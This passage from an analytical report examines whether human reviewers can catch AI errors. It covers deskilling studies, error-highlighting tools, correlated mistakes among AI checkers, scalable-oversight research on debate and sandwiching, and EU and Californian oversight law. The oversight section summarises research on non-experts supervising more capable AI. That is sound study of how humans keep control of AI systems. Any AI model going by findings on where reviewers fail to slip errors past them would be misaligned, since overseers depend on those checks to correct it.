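Giving experts time to look for errors that only they can see works only if the organisation still has experts who are good at the work. Once AI takes over a task, people who no longer do it may get worse at it, newcomers may never learn it, and people who leave may take knowledge that nobody wrote down.

All three make AI errors harder to catch. Experts often notice a mistake because the AI's answer differs from the one they would have given. If their skill fades, their own answers become less reliable and they catch fewer mistakes, even though their qualifications are unchanged. Newcomers who never learn the work remain generalist reviewers, whatever their job title. When long-serving staff leave, equally skilled colleagues may not know, for example, that one supplier's seals crack in cold weather, so an AI design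 that uses those seals looks fine to them. Harlequin may have lost this kind of knowledge along with the translators who had worked on the same series for decades.

### Experienced doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

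*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. After that, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

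Before the change, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If AI caused the whole drop, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors found no adenoma when they would have found one before. The missed growths were probably the less dangerous ones, because the average number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

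This was an observational before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

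The rate fell at all four clinics, and it fell furthest at those that started highest. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that those high starting rates were partly luck, which would make a larger fall likely. But by the same reasoning, the rate should have risen at the clinics that started low.

With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI arrived, although the difference could be chance. This result is harder to explain, because earlier randomised trials had found that AI adds about 8 percentage points on average. Either the doctors became so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as different patients or a heavier workload, lowered the rates both with and without AI. The study can't separate these explanations. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters from critics, including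 one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

The closest thing to a replication found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

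| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

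The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may last only while doctors are using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the AI's marks but could still have found the growths without them. Doctors would then recover if their clinic gave up AI, but not if it kept using it, because they would go on waiting for the marks. Neither study measured how many of the AI's misses the doctors caught, which is what matters most for a reviewer.

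Real forgetting probably takes longer than three months. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Sánchez found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians who used AI.

### Programmers who finished the task but learned less

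The evidence on newcomers is easier to interpret because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

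The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which implies a gap of about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but either gap is large. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

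The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), the part of the quiz most like reviewing AI output. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Someone who receives working code from an AI misses that practice.

How people used the AI made a big difference. The table shows the six patterns that Shen and Tamkin found in the screen recordings.

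| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let the AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
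| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the work averaged about 69%, so they learned roughly as much as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated or more able. To find out whether asking for explanations itself preserves learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to do it.

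The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced staff can miss out on learning too. A senior engineer who lets AI handle every new tool may end up reviewing code for tools they have never understood.

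Other experiments found different average effects, but people in them fared better when they asked AI for explanations or hints than when they had it do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises an experiment with 211 people in which access to AI raised scores on later tests taken without it, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help made people perform worse when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

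Medical trainees may also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. The support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also seem to have learned from the AI they used.

Juniors who work with AI can therefore still learn. They are most at risk of not learning in jobs that consist mainly of approving finished output, because a reviewer who clicks through drafts all day does much the same as the programmers who had the AI write everything. The employer may not notice, since the work still looks good. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, tells Scientific American that people in this position are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

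### Ford's missing engineers

In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands for the first time in 16 years in J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, which measures problems in a new car's first 90 days. Ford gave much of the credit to about 350 experienced engineers it had brought in or promoted, and one of its executives admitted that the company had relied too heavily on AI.

*Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026) quotes Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, as saying that Ford "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and feeding in its design requirements. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) reports Poon's explanation that the AI wasn't fundamentally broken. Experienced people had left before they could pass on what they knew, and the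 automated tools made weak information worse instead of catching design flaws.

This explanation makes sense, because a system that has only the written requirements can check a design only against them. If experienced engineers know that a certain kind of latch tends to jam but nobody wrote it down, a design with that latch will pass. A newer engineer who reviews the AI's verdict against the same documents will pass it too.

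Ford kept the AI and had the specialists rebuild it to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line. The specialists also lead troubleshooting sessions and mentor junior staff. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) reports that one specialist, Samuel Matt, and his team found a fault in the Explorer's new manual tailgate option during testing, before it went on sale.

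Many headlines said that Ford had rehired 350 engineers, but that figure includes people Ford hired for the first time or promoted. *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* (Revell, 2026) puts the number rehired at about 300, which is hard to reconcile with Carscoops' report that Ford recruited engineers from other carmakers and suppliers and promoted others internally. The promotions suggest that some of the missing expertise had been in the company all along.

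There is also little support for the claim in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) that Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI. Carscoops traces the shortage to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs, which Ford said was meant to reduce bureaucracy and layers of management. According to Stan, Poon was vague about why the engineers had left. The case is therefore better evidence about the harm of losing experienced people than about replacing them with AI, though it does show that AI didn't fill the gap they left.

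The engineers may not deserve all the credit for the ranking either. Ford also introduced daily problem-solving meetings and now tests vehicles for the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles. A year earlier, about two years after it began hiring specialists, it ranked only tenth among mainstream brands. Engineers' work can take years to reach customers, so the delay doesn't rule out their influence, but other changes may also have contributed. Ford still leads the industry in recalls, though these can involve cars designed before the specialists arrived. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, says lower warranty and recall costs have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. These explanations come from Ford, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested them.

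Ford could hire people with the expertise it had lost, as Klarna did when it began recruiting human agents again, partly because other companies still employed such people. If a whole industry stopped training engineers, there would be nobody to hire. Outside recruits know in general how parts fail, but they can't know why Ford made a particular design choice ten years ago unless somebody there remembers.

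### When a lost skill is no longer needed

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their own way, and most manage well anyway. Van de Sande and colleagues compare medical AI to calculators and autopilots, and call the change in Poland "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. This is possible, but the Polish study didn't show that the doctors had improved at anything else.

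The argument for accepting a loss of expertise is strongest where AI does better than the experts ever did. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, sums up one side of the debate for Science Media Centre as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The Polish clinics are a poor example, because even with AI they didn't find more adenomas than before. But their AI dates from 2021, and a better system could make the argument much stronger. Even then, the argument would hold only if the AI stayed available, there was another way to catch its failures, and someone was able to judge it.

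Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, warns in the same collection of comments that doctors who are used to AI may do worse than they originally did if a cyber-attack takes it away. The colonoscopy figures give a rough idea of how often that would have to happen to cancel the benefit. Suppose the doctors' rate without AI really did fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and that a good AI adds the 8.1 points found in trials, which brings them to 30.5%. If the AI is unavailable for a share *u* of examinations, then

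Average detection rate = 30.5% − 8.1% × *u*.

This equals the original 28.4% when *u* is about 26%. The AI would have to be down for more than a quarter of examinations before patients as a group did worse than they did originally, so ordinary outages are a weak argument against relying on it. Outages matter more in work where one bad day can cause a disaster. Employers also have to consider that a supplier might withdraw the product or raise its price once none of their staff can work without it.

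The AI's failures are a bigger problem because the usual measures of success can hide them. In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' detection rates without AI held up well. But Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and only 0.7% of those examined with it. They suspect that the AI distracts doctors with tiny growths. *Reply to Henry and East*, by the researchers who ran the study, answers that there were only 47 cancers, that most differences probably come from the patients, and that AI would hardly affect the detection of cancers averaging 2 cm across.

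The researchers' answer seems more likely, since a 2 cm cancer is hard to overlook. But if Henry and East were right, the adenoma detection rate wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one. A hospital that lets its doctors' skills fade would need another check, such as tracking which patients develop cancer after a clear result.

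Someone also has to choose those checks and decide what the right answers are. A few experts can audit a sample of the AI's work, so not every employee has to keep the old skill. But those experts need to keep doing some of the work themselves, and eventually they need successors. An employer that has given all the junior work to AI may not discover that it has no successors until the last experts retire.

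## Can tools, training or a second AI make up for missing expertise?

To help its generalist reviewers, an employer short of experts can buy software that marks likely errors, add a second AI as a checker, train the reviewers, have AI systems argue the case in front of them, or pass the hardest cases to its few remaining experts. Each of these has raised accuracy in at least one test. The help was most dependable when it gave reviewers something they could confirm, such as a missing fact or a quotation from a source, and least dependable when it gave them another opinion to accept or reject.

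### Highlighting likely errors

Highlights show reviewers where to look. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a 2024 experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture in which Accenture's business researchers used ChatGPT drafts to write two summaries of company profiles. One group saw drafts without highlights. A second saw possibly false statements highlighted in orange and a list in blue of facts from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt and other sources. The experiment had 140 participants, according to Fortune (2024).

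People with plain drafts detected 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for those who saw only the problems marked and 48% for those who also saw purple markings. The group with plain drafts also missed more errors overall, 31% more in the first task and 10% more in the second. Marking only the problems didn't clearly slow people down, but adding purple markings made the tasks take 43% and 61% longer.

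The highlighting tripled the detection of omissions, but the tool was hypothetical and the researchers produced the marks partly by hand, so the result shows what an accurate tool could do. The blue list came from comparing the draft with the prompt, so it couldn't have included a step that no document mentions, which is the kind of omission only an expert would notice.

Highlighting is less clearly useful to experts. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Another 18 prepared one set of highlights or judged the results. For each language, three translators worked without highlights and three worked with each of three kinds of highlight.

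The researchers planted 13 serious errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without them. Yet most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some found the highlights distracting. The total number of errors left in a sample of the finished texts varied a lot.

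| Version | Errors left, Italian | Errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Highlights where other translators had made changes | 44 | 120 |
| Highlights from a trained error detector | 99 | 134 |
| Highlights where the translation system was unsure | 119 | 84 |

Each group had only three translators, so one careless person could change a figure considerably, and the table can't show which kind of highlight is best. The lowest count came from highlights that other professional translators had in effect supplied, so that result doesn't help an employer who wants to do without professional translators.

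The translators changed only 20–37% of the highlighted text, measured in characters. This is partly because some highlights covered a whole word when only its ending needed changing, but much of the highlighted text was probably fine. A translator can check the highlighted text against the English and move on. A monolingual post-editor with the same highlights would know where an error might be, but often couldn't tell whether there was one or how to fix it. Setting out an AI's decisions as separate steps, as Virk and Liu did for marketing professionals, has the same limitation.

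### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can supply knowledge of the subject. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak had, for example, deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they reported only the results that suited them.

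The systems date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably catch more errors. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal to a generalist. The best system wrote 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Presumably some of the other comments identified real flaws in the original papers and others were wrong. A psychologist could sort them, but a generalist would have to accept, reject or pass on about 51 technical comments per paper, or about 364 if the employer pooled all 11 systems without removing duplicates.

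*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false alarms as well as detection rates. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested 12 AI systems. Their own system, Skepthical, did best in astrophysics, finding 71% of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best in machine learning, finding 81%. For most systems, fewer than 10% of complaints about the original papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI judges made nearly all these assessments, so the figures are approximate.

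The set-up made a big difference. Given the same one-sentence instruction, three leading models caught 61%, 37% and 12% of the astrophysics errors. The hardest of these errors to catch were false claims about what a cited paper says. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, caught 47% of them, while no other system caught more than 27%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could have downloaded the same papers but never did. An employer buying an AI checker should therefore find out what it always checks rather than what it can check.

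Good AI reviewers can compete with experts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) drew on ratings by 45 scientists of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60%, against 48% for each paper's best human reviewer, though it also made more incorrect criticisms. Adding an AI checker is an easy decision if a generalist would otherwise work alone. But two AI reviewers were much more likely than two human reviewers to raise the same point (21% versus 3%), so each additional AI adds fewer new points.

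### Why AI checkers miss the same errors

Two checkers are much better than one only if they miss different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

Share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

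The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The table applies the formula to two checkers that each miss 30 errors in 100.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 9 |
| 0.26 | 14 |
| 0.36 | 17 |
| 1 (identical) | 30 |

The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of whether AI models' internal signals could tell true claims from false ones. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Pairing models from different families only reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, and there was no reduction with a second method of reading the signals. Buying the checking model from a different company than the writing model is sensible but doesn't help much by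 itself.

Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. If the 11 systems in Litvak's test had missed errors independently of each other, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them.

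An employer also has to decide how to combine the systems' results. Acting on every complaint catches the most errors but includes every false alarm. A majority vote removes many false alarms but misses any error that only one system noticed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A Colombian lawyer might recognise the right answer when only two models give it, but a generalist would have little reason to choose it.

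Agreement among AI judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

Checkers that work in different ways may overlap less in the errors they catch. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors and Claude Code caught 27%, and whether one caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did. By the formula above, the two together would catch about 60%. If an employer already has an AI that reads the text, adding a tool that opens the sources or reruns the calculations will therefore probably help more than adding another AI that reads the same text.

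### Practice, and help that leaves the judgement to the reviewer

Generalists can get better at checking with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to use web searches to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The average worker was right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the pool had more practice. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker workers leaving. Fact-checking is also unusually easy to improve at through practice, because a generalist can often look up the answer.

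The researchers also gave some workers an AI assistant and varied what it showed them. On the sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, showing workers search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the assistant's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, these workers did no worse than unaided workers. Workers who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did clearly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

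Once people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest version, which included the assistant's verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. Employers therefore can't assume that a tool that helps new reviewers will still help them a year later.

### Can a non-expert supervise an AI that knows more?

AI safety researchers study a version of this problem because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes one method, called sandwiching. The AI's ability falls between that of a non-expert, who can't do the task or check it unaided, and that of an expert. The non-expert supervises the AI with some form of help, and researchers measure how far the result falls short of what the expert would achieve.

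*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an encouraging early test. People who could question an AI assistant answered difficult questions better than the assistant alone or people without it. The instructions suggested that participants ask the assistant for the best argument for each answer, and that they restart the conversation occasionally because it tended not to contradict what it had already said.

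In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data and were less optimistic. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. That strategy works only as long as people know things the AI doesn't.

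In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI, an old OpenAI model, was right on three of each person's four questions. A tutorial taught participants how to question the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's first answer.

When the AI's first answer was wrong, people ended up right in 72 of 192 cases, a detection rate of about 38%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. When its first answer was right, people still got about 18% of the questions wrong. At those rates, letting a reviewer overrule the AI improves the results only if the AI is wrong more than about 32% of the time, and few employers would use an AI with such a high error rate.

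Some participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. They weren't clearly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a non-expert judge. Its supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

In a 2024 study by Khan and co-authors, debate between stronger AI models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Results have been mixed in studies where the debaters had no such advantage. A proofreader who can't read the English original is in much the same position as Khan's judges, so publishers could try having two AIs debate the text while quoting from it.

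Carro and colleagues tested debate on people without giving the debaters a hidden text. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, and roughly half started with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, didn't help. When small groups read a debate and then voted, with confident members' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

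These are improvements, but the judges started below the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin. With about 100 people in each part of the experiment, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. Debate seems to have corrected misconceptions without giving people anything close to an expert's judgement. Weaker AI judges were no more reliable. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

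### Sending hard cases to an expert

Escalating only the hard cases to experts saves their scarce time, but someone or something has to recognise those cases first. Jain and colleagues measured how well an AI does this. Their AI fact-checker judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times, and they treated the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They sent the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence to online workers rather than experts.

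The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the uncertain ones, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the AI's search results and quotations. But nobody reviewed the AI's high-confidence verdicts, which contained about 125 of its 236 errors, so accuracy would have reached only about 93.5% even if the people had made no mistakes.

In the example below, an employer has 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong, and an expert who catches 80% of errors and has time for 150 drafts. The middle row assumes flags as good as those in Jain's study, which picked out 47% of the errors by marking about 15% of the sentences.

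| How the employer chooses the 150 drafts | Wrong drafts the expert sees | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5 | 6 | 44 |
| By the AI's confidence | 23.5 | 19 | 31 |
| Perfectly | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The flags triple the number of errors the expert catches, so they are well worth having. But 31 errors still go uncaught, 26 or 27 of them in drafts the expert never saw.

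A generalist can instead choose which cases to send to an expert, but may not know when to ask for help. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right only 75% of the time. If they had escalated only when they felt unsure, a quarter of their confident answers would have been wrong and no expert would have checked them. Schwartz's monolingual editor was a much better judge of when to ask, probably because knowing the science made it easier to tell when a sentence didn't make sense.

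Generalists can also escalate too many outputs. If they behaved like Recchia's participants and 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, they would escalate about 183, of which only seven or eight would be wrong. A random selection of the same size would include about four wrong outputs. Real reviewers may well do better than people answering quiz questions about Lojban, but an employer should test this before relying on them.

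Fixed rules can help because they don't depend on anyone's confidence. A translation agency could send every sentence that contains a dose to a translator, and a clinic could send every patient who mentions a past suicide attempt to a therapist. The employer should also have the expert audit a random sample of unflagged drafts to find out what the flags and rules miss.

### When a generalist is enough

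A generalist is a good reviewer when a direct test can reveal the errors that matter. Someone who can't program can run a file-sorting script on a copy of a folder and see whether every file ends up in the right place. This test doesn't show whether the script is secure, so the employer has to know which properties the test covers. Usually an expert has to determine that, but may need to do so only once for each kind of work.

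A checklist can do the same for some omissions. All 11 of Litvak's AI systems failed to notice that a paper no longer said its authors had reported every measure. A reviewer with no training in psychology could have caught this if a psychologist had put "Does the paper say that it reports all measures and exclusions?" on a checklist. Likewise, a Portuguese speaker who knows no English could check that each new version of eBay's help page tells bidders they need an account. A checklist works for documents that follow a pattern but not for a novel, because someone would have to read the original to write the list.

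Errors that the test or checklist can't reveal should be minor or easy to reverse. A generalist can reasonably approve new wording for a web page, which the company can undo in a minute, but not a translated dosage instruction just because the Italian reads well.

Overruling an accurate AI on instinct can add more errors than it removes, so generalists should correct only what a test or checklist has shown to be wrong and refer other doubts to an expert.

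## What do these findings mean for claims of human oversight?

A company can truthfully tell its customers that a human reviews every output of its AI, whether the reviewer is a translator who compares each sentence with the original or a proofreader who can't read the original. Few customers would consider it a review if someone approved a file every second or two, but a company could make the same claim then too.

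To judge a claim of human oversight, a customer needs to know who the reviewer is, what they can see, how long they have for each item and whether they may reject it. But even good answers don't guarantee that the review works. The doctors in Biro's simulation were qualified and free to rewrite the AI's drafts, yet most of them missed each error. So the customer also needs to know what share of the errors the reviewers catch, and the main laws on human oversight don't require that figure.

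### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight only for AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists some of these systems, including those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I can also count as high-risk. Neither annex covers translating romances, summarising news or answering questions about refunds, so the Act doesn't require a human reviewer for many of the jobs described so far.

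Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop these systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. If the system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

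Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in that role, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Article 26's competence requirement rules out giving the job to whoever is free, but it doesn't specify how much competence is necessary. An employer could argue that a reviewer has to be competent at overseeing the AI, not at doing the work itself. That argument is fair only where a direct test can reveal the errors that matter. An employer would struggle to call its reviewers competent after a test showed that they catch 30% of errors, so employers have a reason not to test them.

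Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the whole block of high-risk rules containing both articles. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). The amendments did not change the wording of the competence duty, judging by the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

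Even then, regulators may find the rules hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) makes this point about the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. A regulator can confirm that a provider's manual contains a warning, but the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study saw a warning on every task and still missed flaws. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover oversight requirements. It also mentions that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific ones. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves oversight.

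### What California requires of health insurers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is narrower and more specific. It covers how health insurers decide whether treatment is medically necessary. AI may not deny, delay or change a patient's care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may do that. They must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

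California already allowed only clinicians to make these denials, and SB 1120 added rules on AI. The new rules took effect in January 2025 and appear to cover reviews before, during and after treatment, according to Yoo and Harned in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. Reviewers need more than a licence to deny a request, so a dermatologist couldn't necessarily refuse a heart operation. But the law covers requests from doctors and other providers, so it doesn't clearly apply to triage like Kaiser's, where the patient hasn't yet seen anyone who could make a request.

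The table compares the two laws on the five points that a claim of human review leaves open.

| What the claim leaves open | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | A licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues |
| What they can see | Enough to interpret the output and notice malfunctions | The doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
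| How long they have | No minimum, but deployers must provide the necessary support | No minimum |
| Whether they may refuse | They must be able to override or stop the system | The clinician makes the decision |
| What share of errors they catch | No required rate or measurement | No required rate or measurement |

SB 1120 generally gives the insurer at most five business days to decide on a request for future or current treatment, or 72 hours if the patient is in serious danger. A clinician who denied requests without opening the files would still break the law, which requires them to consider the patient's history.

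The insurer must also periodically review the AI tool's performance and outcomes, which is the closest either law comes to measuring errors in this process. But a tool's accuracy doesn't show how many of its mistakes the clinicians catch.

The detection rate depends on the reviewer, the AI and the kind of error, which is a good reason not to write a minimum into law. No single figure would suit both credit scoring and cancer treatment. A law could still require organisations to measure and publish their rate.

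### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people can't do the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms seem legitimate.

Suppose a welfare office learns that its software wrongly flags many claimants for fraud. If a rule requires human oversight, the office can respond that a caseworker makes the final decision, rather than having to defend the software, repair it or stop using it. If the caseworker accepts nearly all of the software's recommendations, the rule makes the office harder to criticise without helping claimants.

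The experiments on wrong medical advice partly support Green's first point, since less expert clinicians often followed the AI's mistakes. But the point is too strong as a general rule, because Taobao's workers did well when the system brought them in at the limits of the AI's abilities. This suggests that people can oversee AI when they know the work and are shown where to look.

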